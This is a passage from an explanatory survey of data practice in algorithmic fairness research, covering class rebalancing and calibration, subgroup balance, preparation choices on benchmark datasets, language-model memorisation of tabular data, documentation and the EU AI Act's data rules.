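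That difference may be real. If the model can tell the groups apart, the weights make it overstate the risk of group 2 patients and understate the risk of group 1 patients. A patient with a true risk of 20% would get a prediction of about 33% in group 2 and 18% in group 1. If both groups share one threshold, this has much the same effect as lowering it for group 2. This probably explains why reweighing helped young borrowers so much in the Romanian loan data.

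### How balanced classes distort probabilities

Rebalancing distorts a model's predicted probabilities, which many users need in addition to a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a bank trains a fraud model on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest applications, although only 1.1% of real applications are fraudulent. Balancing the classes multiplies the odds of fraud (the chance of fraud divided by the chance of honesty) by 0.989 / 0.011, or about 90. An application with a true risk of 5% has odds of 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. The model learns odds of 4.73, which correspond to a probability of 4.73 / 5.73, or 83%. A bank that took this number literally would treat every application at that level of risk as probably fraudulent, although on average 19 out of 20 would be honest.

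When the researcher has dropped or repeated records at random, a formula corrects the error. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, gives it as

corrected p = p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × s],

where r is the true positive share divided by the share in training, and s is the same ratio for negatives. Here r = 0.011 / 0.5 = 0.022 and s = 0.989 / 0.5 = 1.978. For p = 0.83, the result is 0.0183 / (0.0183 + 0.336), or about 5%.

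The correction doesn't change the order of the applicants, so a 50% threshold on the balanced model selects the same people as a 1.1% threshold on an ideal model trained on the original data. Balancing the outcomes can therefore change a fairness gap just by lowering the effective threshold.

The earlier X-ray example shows the size of this effect. With a shared threshold, the hospital found 80% of ill patients in group A and 71% in group B. If it lowers the threshold to find 95% in group A, it finds 91% in group B. The gap in true positive rates shrinks from 9 percentage points to 4, but the gap in false alarms grows from 9 points to 12. A paper that balanced the outcomes and reported only equal opportunity would show an improvement, although a hospital could get the same result by moving the threshold.

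### Evidence from clinical prediction

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested such corrections on a model that predicts ovarian cancer. They trained logistic regression on data from 2,695 women with a tumour, 19% of whom had cancer, using the original data and versions balanced by undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. When they tested the models on 674 other women, all four versions had an area under the ROC curve of 0.79 to 0.80.

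At a threshold of 50%, the model trained on the original data found 31% of cancers and had few false alarms, while the models trained on balanced data found 69% to 75%. Lowering the original model's threshold to 19.2%, the cancer rate in the training data, gave results in the same range. But the balanced models overstated the odds of cancer by a factor of about 3.7 to 4.5, close to the 4.2 that the class proportions predict. By a standard measure that weighs unnecessary treatments against cancers found, doctors who refer patients at a risk of 30% or more would do more harm using these models than referring nobody. In simulations of 24 further scenarios, balancing did not systematically improve the ranking of patients either.

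Results on real clinical data were similar. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models for ten prediction tasks covering more than 600,000 patients, balancing only the training data. The median change in the area under the ROC curve was between −0.002 and −0.01. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

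In a task on undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people had, undersampling raised one model's Brier score (lower is better) from 0.027 to 0.184. Predicting a 4% risk for everyone would have scored 0.038. The one clear gain in ranking was for low blood sugar in the eICU records, where undersampling raised the area under the curve from 0.88 to 0.91 but also raised the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

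Damage from SMOTE is harder to correct than damage from random sampling. Liu trained two kinds of tree-based model on five datasets, including Adult and German Credit, and measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The gap was 0.052 without resampling, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. When Liu tested the correction formula on SMOTE-trained models, it failed, and the gap rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing what the rare cases look like as well as how many there are, while the formula accounts only for their number.

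Refitting the probabilities on held-out records with the original proportions reduced the gap to 0.026. This step needs extra data and may not always be enough. According to Intharah and colleagues, Carriero and colleagues ran simulations and found errors that recalibration could not fully correct.

Liu attributes the worst result, a gap of 0.395 on a dataset with 34 positives, mainly to the tiny training set that undersampling left behind. The evidence for this is weak because the comparison sample of the same size also had balanced classes. The changed class proportions alone could produce an error this large, since a model that learned nothing from balanced data would give everyone a probability of about 50%, when the true rate was 1.4%.

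Among 14 medical studies in which Intharah and colleagues could compare calibration with and without oversampling, oversampling made calibration worse in nine, did no harm in four and had mixed results in one. Oversampling does help simpler models at a fixed threshold. In their own benchmark, the oversampling method SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of comparisons on a score that rewards balanced error rates at the threshold, but in 49.7% on the area under the ROC curve. With random forests and gradient boosting, two strong methods for tabular data, choosing a better threshold without resampling beat SMOTE even on the balanced error score.

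### Eleven training mixes for each attribute

None of these clinical studies compared protected groups. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether a group benefits from having more records in the training data. They used chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, skin images from HAM10000 and online comments to be classified as toxic or harmless. For each attribute, such as sex, age or type of image, they split the records into two groups and built eleven training sets of equal size, with one group's share rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They retrained the last layer of an existing model on each set and measured the model's balanced accuracy for each group.

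Researchers summarised the effect as a slope, the change in accuracy for a group as its share of the training data rises from 0 to 100%. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether its training data included only older patients or none. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included no images from that source.

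Alloula and colleagues found that three usual reasons for balancing data did not consistently predict which groups would gain more from it. These were that the group was scarce in the original training data, that the original model performed poorly on it, and that its outcomes were very unbalanced. For example, patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the original X-ray data but did not benefit from a larger share.

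Their own explanation concerns the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it converts an image or text into before making a prediction. If the representations of ill men and ill women overlap, and those of healthy men and women do too, the model can apply what it learns from one sex to the other. If they lie far apart, the model needs examples from both. The researchers measured separation with the total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. They compared only people with the same label, so that a difference in base rates would not count as separation.

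They also proved a limit. If the distance is at most ε for both labels, then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

With ε = 0.02 and a change of 0.01 in overall accuracy, no new mix can change either group's accuracy by more than 0.05. The proof covers models whose representation stays fixed. It shows that balancing matters little when the groups overlap, but not that balancing helps when they are far apart. The evidence that it helps is a correlation between separation and slope, which also held when the researchers retrained whole models. They tried to test whether separation causes the slope by forcing the groups closer together in one model. Separation fell by about 13% and the slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00, but the change in slope is so small that it is weak evidence of a cause.

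A more practical test used two foundation models for chest X-rays. The groups defined by X-ray view or procedure were the most separated, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. As predicted, balancing by view or procedure raised the average accuracy of the groups by two to three points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

Alloula and colleagues kept the training set the same size, so every extra image of one group replaced an image of the other. A hospital might get better results by collecting more images of a small group without removing any of the other group. Every attribute had only two values, so a finding about White and non-White patients is weak evidence about Hispanic or Asian patients separately. The distance is also unreliable for small groups, the smallest of which had 60 images. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse the result to justify not collecting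 data on marginalised groups.

The best choice of training set can also depend on the number of positive cases. Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues trained models to recognise an enlarged heart on images of younger patients only, older patients only, or both. With 100 positive images, each single-age set gave a better overall result than the mixed set, even though a mixed set is a sensible default. With 500, there was no significant difference.

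### Balancing in student prediction

Some of the better evidence that balancing can reduce bias comes from education. *Leveraging Class Balancing Techniques to Alleviate Algorithmic Bias for Predictive Tasks* (Sha, Raković and colleagues, 2022) tested class balancing for predictions about students. According to the summary in *Fair for a few* (Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues, 2025), training on an artificially balanced dataset made the model less biased but slightly less accurate. *Towards Equity and Algorithmic Fairness in Student Grade Prediction* (Jiang and Pardos) sampled groups in inverse proportion to their past results and improved predictions for historically underserved students.

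Other studies found little or no benefit from rebalancing. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of language models in education, describes dropout predictions for online courses in which oversampling minority groups failed to reduce bias and may have increased it for some groups. The review attributes this to the model relying too heavily on a few repeated students. In the knowledge-tracing audit of Eedi and the Open University, giving more weight to scarce combinations of group and answer barely changed the gaps.

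*Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation* compared methods for reducing bias by altering the training data. Across four education datasets, it found no strong relation between how much a method changed the data and how much bias it removed.

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Class balancing lowers the effective threshold, so it can narrow a gap in true positive rates without improving how well the model ranks students. The knowledge-tracing audit used ABROCA, which would not reflect that narrower gap.

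### Data imbalanced in both outcome and group

Fraud data often have few frauds and few people from the protected group. Yalcin and colleagues used the base file of the Bank Account Fraud suite and counted 4.3% of applicants as older, compared with 23% in the suite's description. Their 900,000 training records included 9,926 frauds, 1,332 of them in the older group. They compared the original data with versions that balanced the outcomes, the groups, or every combination of the two. The last version could include only 1,332 records per combination, the number of frauds in the older group, so it used 0.6% of the training data.

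When only the groups were balanced, logistic regression, random forests, support vector machines and a bias-reduction method called learning fair representations flagged no fraud, so Yalcin and colleagues could not calculate a ratio between the groups. With fraud still at 1.1%, few applications reach a predicted risk of 50%. The models did flag fraud when the outcomes were balanced.

Balancing groups as well as outcomes did not improve the bias-reduction method in Yalcin and colleagues' results, although they conclude that it works best when both are balanced. Older applicants were 1.18 times as likely as younger ones to be flagged either way, and the method found 53% of frauds with both balanced, compared with 57% with only outcomes balanced.

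They then searched for the best degree of balancing, which differed widely between models. The random forest did best with fully balanced outcomes and almost the original group proportions, while logistic regression did best with the original outcome proportions and partly balanced groups. These settings are uncertain because the search used a sample of 5,000 applications, which would contain about 55 frauds at the original rate, perhaps seven of them from older applicants.

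Methods that ignore class imbalance can look fair because they predict the common outcome for nearly everyone. *Continuous Fair SMOTE* (2025), which adapts SMOTE to records that arrive one after another, compared its method on census data with FAHT, a fairness method that makes no allowance for class imbalance. FAHT had very small gaps in false positive rates between groups, probably for this reason.

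### Telling the cases apart

Balancing the groups is worth trying when the same features predict different outcomes in each group, as in the earlier example where 45% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 returned despite having the same readings. For images and text, Alloula and colleagues' distance can indicate whether the groups differ in this way. For tabular data, a researcher can train a model on group 1 alone and test it on group 2. If it does as well on group 2 as a model trained on both groups, changing the proportions will probably not help.

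Balancing the outcomes in the training data is mainly useful for simple models with a fixed threshold. A fair comparison is with the same model trained on the original data and given a better threshold. If the balanced model still has smaller gaps between groups at the same overall false positive rate, the improvement doesn't come only from changing the threshold.

Reweighing helps when base rates differ between groups because of how the data were recorded, rather than because the groups themselves differ. In the example where doctors recorded 27% of group A and 18% of group B as ill, reweighing would give both groups a rate of 22.5%. If the groups were equally ill, this would remove the recording error. If group A really had more illness, a model trained on the reweighed data would overstate illness in group B relative to group A.

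### Keeping real proportions in the test data

Researchers should rebalance only the training records, after setting the test records aside. If they apply SMOTE first, it will build some artificial training records from test patients, and the model will train on information from the test set. Intharah and colleagues cite more than 20 studies of preterm birth whose near-perfect scores fell sharply when other researchers split the data before oversampling. Of 110 published applications of resampling that they examined in full, 46 resampled the whole dataset before splitting it.

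Test data should also keep the proportions of the population in which the model will be used, because selection rates, precision and accuracy all depend on the base rate. Yalcin and colleagues state that their test data kept the original fraud rate of 1.1%. But they report that, after balancing every cell, logistic regression found 76% of frauds with a precision of 0.77 and an accuracy of 0.76. At a fraud rate of 1.1%, a model with those error rates would have a precision of about 0.03, meaning that roughly 3 in 100 flagged applicants would be fraudsters. The reported precision therefore almost certainly comes from balanced test data, which greatly overstates the precision the model would have in use.

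An auditor can collect extra real records from a small group to measure its error rates more precisely. To calculate any figure that combines groups or outcomes, though, the auditor has to weight the records back to their real proportions.

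## Preparing the data, comparing methods and documenting the choices

Besides deciding whether to rebalance a dataset, a researcher picks a version of the file, chooses which groups to compare, divides the label into two classes, handles missing values and splits the records into training and test sets. Any of these choices can change the reported gap between groups, and many papers do not describe them all.

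### From the download to the test set

One dataset name often covers several files. The table lists those in FairGround, the corpus that Simson and colleagues released in 2025.

| Dataset | Rows in each version |
|---|---|
| Adult | 32,560 |
| COMPAS | 11,757, 6,172 or 4,743 |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211, 41,188, 4,521 or 4,119 |
| Law School | 22,407 or 18,692 |
| German Credit | 1,000 in all four, but with 21, 21, 25 or 65 columns |

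The Adult entry holds only the donors' training set, about two thirds of the full 48,842 records. The smaller Law School file is named after Le Quy and colleagues but has 2,106 fewer rows than their survey reports. FairGround leaves out three other COMPAS files because it is unclear how they differ from ProPublica's release. Papers should give the file name and row count so readers can check that they have the same data.

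Researchers then decide which groups to keep. COMPAS has six racial categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. In a 2024 study of data practices, Simson and colleagues examined 69 papers that used COMPAS and could tell how 59 of them handled race. They found eight approaches. Thirty-eight papers dropped some groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept all six. Fifty-three used only two groups, most often African-American and Caucasian defendants. Only the paper that kept all six treated Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups.

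The study measured how these approaches changed the make-up of the file, not the fairness scores, but the scores can change too. Suppose a model wrongly flags 40% of 1,000 Black defendants who do not reoffend, 20% of 700 White ones and 35% of 300 Hispanic ones. If the researcher drops the Hispanic defendants, the gap between Black and White defendants is 20 points. If the researcher merges the Hispanic and White defendants, the merged group's rate is 24.5% and its gap with Black defendants is 15.5 points. In both cases, the reader cannot see that the model wrongly flags Hispanic defendants almost as often as Black ones. Simson and colleagues recommend keeping small groups and reporting the uncertainty of their results.

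Dividing the label into two classes also involves deciding which class is positive. FairGround records which outcome is good for the person and treats it as positive by default, but it can instead treat the more common outcome as positive. On Adult, these options select opposite classes, because most people earn less than $50,000. An equal opportunity difference would compare how well the model finds high earners across groups under the first option, and low earners under the second.

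Missing values can distort a comparison if they are more common in one group. Li and colleagues compared language models with older bias-reduction methods and deleted every row with a missing value, which removes about 7% of Adult. Suppose a hospital has no blood test for 80 of the 200 patients in group 2, because doctors rarely test people who seem well. If 20 of the 200 return and only 2 of those had no test, deleting the 80 untested patients leaves 18 returns among 120 patients and raises the group's base rate from 10% to 15%.

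By default, FairGround fills in missing numbers with the median and missing categories with a placeholder. This keeps everyone in the data, but it gives untested patients the median blood value, which may be wrong for them. The researcher should calculate the median from the training set only, so that no information from the test set reaches the model.

Li and colleagues also measured how the make-up of the test set affects fairness results. Earlier studies had reported good results for language models on test sets with equal numbers of people in each combination of group and label. Li and colleagues ran the same methods on 512 Adult records balanced in this way and on 512 drawn at random. With the random records, the average statistical parity difference was 138% larger and the equal opportunity difference 50% larger.

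The first increase is unsurprising because balancing removes the difference in base rates between men and women, which affects selection rates but not true positive rates. The second increase may come largely from chance. A random sample of 512 contains about 19 women with high incomes, compared with 128 in the balanced set. If a model's true positive rate were 60% for both sexes, chance alone would produce an average measured gap of about 0.10 on the random set and 0.05 on the balanced one.

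Repeating an experiment with several random seeds, each of which gives a different split, makes the result depend less on any one test set. Li and colleagues used three seeds and the FairGround experiment used five. However, more seeds do not remove the uncertainty that comes from having few people in a group. German Credit has about 80 young borrowers who were bad customers. Even if a researcher tests on all of them, a true positive rate of 0.6 for this group has a 95% interval of about ±0.11, regardless of the number of seeds.

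### Seven ways of preparing Bank Marketing

The second case study in the 2024 paper by Simson and colleagues measures how data preparation affects fairness scores. Nine papers in their sample used Bank Marketing and prepared it in seven different ways. Between them, they used two of the dataset's four files. Most took age as the protected attribute, others took marital status or job, and one used both age and job. The papers split age into two groups in three ways, and those with almost the same split placed people aged exactly 60 in different groups.

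Simson and colleagues trained 13 ordinary models on each of the seven versions and averaged the results over ten splits. They ranked the models once by F1, a score that combines precision and the true positive rate, and once by the gap in true positive rates between groups. They call this gap the equalized odds difference, but their formula is for the equal opportunity difference. They compared the rankings from different versions using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders.

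| Models ranked by | Average rank correlation between versions |
|---|---|
| F1 | 0.75 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.04 |

A researcher aiming for a high F1 would therefore choose similar models on each version, but the fairest model on one version could be among the least fair on another. In one case, one version's second-fairest model was the second-least fair on another. Rankings by the gap in selection rates were more stable than those based on true positive rates, probably because true positive rates use only the customers who opened a deposit, about 12% of the file. Fairness rankings of published bias-reduction methods were also unstable.

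Preparation may not explain all of the disagreement between the rankings. The seven versions use different protected attributes, and a model that treats age groups equally may not treat married and single people equally. Chance also matters, because few customers under 25 or over 60 opened a deposit. Ranking the models on two different splits of the same version would help check for this. If those rankings also disagree, the models differ too little in fairness for this dataset to separate them.

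A researcher can also run the comparison under every reasonable combination of choices, which is called a multiverse analysis. For example, two files, three age groupings and three treatments of missing values give 18 combinations. Reporting the range of results over all 18 makes it harder to pick, even by accident, the combination that favours a new method.

### Seven methods on 136 tasks

The FairGround experiment tested how much the choice of dataset affects a comparison of bias-reduction methods. Simson and colleagues combined the 44 datasets with their protected attributes to get 136 tasks. For datasets with up to three protected attributes, they also tested pairs of attributes, such as sex and race together. They trained seven bias-reduction methods and a plain logistic regression on each task with five seeds, for a total of 5,440 models.

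| Method | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Learning fair representations | Before training | Recodes the features so that they reveal less about the group |
| Disparate impact remover | Before training | Adjusts feature values so that they look alike across groups |
| Adversarial debiasing | During training | Trains the model against a second one that tries to guess the group |
| Meta-algorithm | During training | Trains under a chosen fairness constraint |
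| GerryFair | During training | Searches for subgroups with unequal errors and penalises them |
| Grid search reduction | During training | Trains many models with different weights and picks one |
| Group-specific thresholds | After training | Sets a separate threshold for each group |

The paper gives the last method a different name, calibrated equalized odds, in one of its tables. AI Fairness 360, the software that supplied the methods, implements the two as separate techniques, so anyone repeating the experiment should check which one the code uses.

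Many interventions changed the scores by 0.01 or less compared with plain logistic regression. Some of these tasks may have had little bias to remove, but the experiment also merged all minorities into one group, which can hide bias. Larger gains in fairness often came with lower accuracy.

Learning fair representations, grid search reduction and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but their rankings changed a lot between tasks and no method was consistently best. Learning fair representations sometimes failed to finish training or left only one class in the data. A comparison that leaves out failed runs without reporting them will make a method like this look better than it is.

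Simson and colleagues then trained random forests to predict how well each method would do from dataset characteristics. How accurately the other features reveal the protected attribute mattered for every method. This fits Ceccon and colleagues' finding that label errors do more harm when features reveal the group. Differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others. For adversarial debiasing, the types of column in the table mattered more, perhaps because it uses a neural network, which is sensitive to how the data are encoded.

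These results show which characteristics help to predict a method's success, but not whether a high value makes success more or less likely. The 136 tasks also come from only 22 sources, so a pattern may partly reflect a few large groups of related files, such as the census tasks.

### Why fixing one gap can widen another

Part of the variation between methods follows from arithmetic. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, studied risk scores that are calibrated overall, meaning that 30% of all people with a score of 0.3 have a positive label. For these scores they prove that

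B + C = MSE × [P(group 2 | positive) − P(group 2 | negative)].

B is the sum of the differences in average score between group 2 and group 1 among people with the same label. C is the sum of the differences in the share of positives between the same groups among people with the same score. Both sums give more weight to labels and scores that are common and include many people from each group. MSE is the Brier score.

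In the hospital example, group 2 makes up 20 of the 180 patients who returned and 180 of the 820 who did not, so the term in square brackets is 0.111 − 0.220 = −0.108. With an MSE of 0.12, B + C must equal −0.013. If the scores are calibrated within each group, C is zero and B is −0.013. After allowing for the weights, patients in group 2 then score about 0.08 lower on average than patients in group 1 with the same outcome. A method that removed this difference while keeping the scores calibrated overall and equally accurate would make B zero and C −0.013. Only a more accurate model brings the total closer to zero. With an MSE of 0.10, the difference in scores would fall to about 0.07.

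In experiments on benchmark datasets, Elzayn and Goldin found that many bias-reduction methods mostly replaced one kind of unfairness with another. A paper that reports a single fairness measure can therefore show an improvement without revealing that another kind of unfairness increased. Adding the gaps together is not a good measure of harm either, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

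### How FairGround picks its small collections

Few researchers can run every experiment on 136 tasks, so Simson and colleagues built smaller collections of tasks on which bias-reduction methods give dissimilar results. For each task, they recorded how much each method changed two performance scores and two fairness scores. They then calculated the rank correlation of these changes between every pair of tasks and selected tasks as follows:

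1. Start with the task that has the lowest average correlation with all the others.
2. Remove all other tasks based on the same dataset.
3. Add the remaining task with the lowest average correlation with those already chosen, and remove its dataset's other tasks.
4. Repeat step 3 until the collection has five tasks or, for the larger version, until no remaining task has a negative average correlation with the collection.

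The larger collection has 22 tasks. The smaller one consists of public insurance coverage by race, Heart Disease by sex, the HMDA mortgage data by sex and race together, New York police stops by sex, race and age together, and a small version of the census employment task by race.

Testing only on the usual three datasets, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, can miss a method's strengths. Each of the seven methods produced the smallest gap in true positive rates on at least one dataset in the whole corpus, but three of the methods did not do so on any of the usual three.

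The selection rule can favor tasks with noisy results, because results that vary by chance also correlate weakly with those on other tasks. Heart Disease has only 303 patients, so noise may partly explain its inclusion in the small collection. The five tasks are useful for finding where a method fails, but their average is a weaker guide to typical performance because the rule selects tasks whose results differ from one another.

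### Language models that have seen the table before

Researchers now also test language models on these datasets by writing each row as text and asking for the label. This creates a new problem because the files have been online for years and may be in the models' training data.

In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorized the Adult dataset. Given the first rows of the file, both models reproduced the next rows word for word, but neither could do so when given rows from a random place in the file. The models also failed to reproduce the survey weight "fnlwgt", which is a good test of memorization because it is almost unique to each person. Online notebooks often print the first few rows of a table, which probably explains why the models could reproduce only those.

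Memorisation can greatly inflate a score. On a dataset of Titanic passengers, which both language models could reproduce from random starting points, GPT-4 predicted survival with 0.98 accuracy, compared with 0.84 for a standard tree-based model trained on the data. On Adult, GPT-4 reached 0.82 and the tree-based model 0.87. The language models had learned which values usually occur together in Adult, but had not memorised the whole dataset.

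A larger study with the same main title, by Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), changed digits that hardly affect the prediction and reformatted the tables. The language models' accuracy fell by an average of six points on datasets they had memorised, but did not fall on datasets released after their training. The average includes datasets that the models had memorised almost completely, so the effect on Adult may be smaller. The study found no sign that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised ACSIncome, the modern replacement for Adult, but it used data from the 2022 survey, which could not have been in either model's training data. Newer models may have been trained on that data.

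Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, used a more sensitive test with two types of multiple-choice question. One hid a fifth of the columns in a real row and offered five ways of filling them in. The other showed five complete rows, only one of them real. They counted a dataset as contaminated if a model did significantly better than guessing. By this standard, Adult was contaminated for all six models in their results table, and the Taiwanese credit card data for five.

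Beating a random guess is weak evidence that a model remembers a dataset, though. In Adult, a married man usually has "Husband" in the relationship column, so a model with ordinary knowledge can rule out some wrong answers without having seen the file. Silvestri and colleagues also compared the models' results with simple statistical baselines and with results on versions of each table that had codes in place of names and categories. But the codes remove ordinary clues as well as remembered ones. *Cleaning or Recalling?*, a 2026 study of language models that clean data, distinguishes between cells that can be predicted from the table's structure and evidence that a model remembers the row.

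It is uncertain how much contamination raises scores on fairness datasets, and Silvestri and colleagues did not measure it. *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (2024) found no clear link between possible contamination and performance, though its test probably flagged many tables by mistake because they had common column names. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, older methods still beat language models on Adult, even newer models such as GPT-5, so any advantage the language models had from memory was not enough to put them ahead.

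Memorisation could affect fairness scores as well as accuracy. A model that remembered every label would have a true positive rate of 1 in each group and look perfectly fair. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) found that none of the five papers it examined, all of which relied on public datasets, had checked for contamination. Researchers can reduce the risk by using survey data collected after a model's training ended, or by testing whether small changes to the records lower the score.

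### What to write down

Many papers leave readers unable to repeat the work. A 2024 study by Simson and colleagues covered 262 experiments with a prediction task. The researchers could not identify the label in 16% of them or the protected attribute in 9%. For half of the experiments, they had to guess which features the model used or could not tell at all. Code was available for only 39% of all the experiments they examined.

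Good documentation lets readers find mistakes. Ten of 22 papers on German Credit reported that they had taken applicants' sex from the file, so a reader who knows about the coding error can disregard those results. The table shows how a study of Bank Marketing could document its choices.

| Choice | Example entry |
|---|---|
| File | bank-additional-full from the UCI repository, 41,188 rows |
| Label | Customer opened a deposit; positive |
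| Protected attribute | Age, 25 to 59 against all others; people aged 60 count as "others" |
| Features | All except age and the length of the last call |
| Missing values | Kept as a separate category |
| Split | 70% training, 30% test, same proportions of each group and label, ten listed seeds |
| Smallest cell | Number of customers outside the age range who opened a deposit, in each test set |

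Simson and colleagues also ask researchers to explain why they chose a dataset and to publish the code that prepares it, even if they share the prepared file.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2021) proposes the datasheet, a standard list of questions for a dataset's creators about why they made it, whom it covers, how they collected and cleaned the records, which uses suit it and who maintains it. Fabris and colleagues wrote shorter descriptions, called data briefs, for more than two hundred datasets. A later user can write a data brief from published information, which makes the format practical for old datasets, but that user may not know, for example, why some people refused to take part.

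In December 2024, an international group published STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations for health data. Some are for dataset creators, who should describe who is in the data and who is missing, explain how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity, and report known sources of bias. The rest are for people who use the data, for example to develop a medical AI system. Users should identify the groups at risk of harm in the intended setting, compare the system's performance across them, and report any groups they could not assess.

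### Data rules in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for companies that provide "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, decide on admission to schools or universities, evaluate learning outcomes or prioritise emergency patients, as well as many medical devices that use AI. The credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

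Under Article 10 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, the data for training and testing such a system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. They must also reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system, so 1970s German loans would be hard to defend as the main data for a lender today. The provider must consider where the data came from, why they were collected and what they are supposed to measure. It must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination, take steps to correct them, and identify gaps in the data. The technical documentation must cover the data's provenance, labelling and cleaning, and the Act lists datasheets as a way to do this.

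Because European data protection law makes these checks difficult, Article 10 allows providers to use information on ethnicity, religion and health to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must protect the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

Under the 2024 text of the Act, these duties apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring and school admission, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the current consolidated version of the Act for the date that applies to them.
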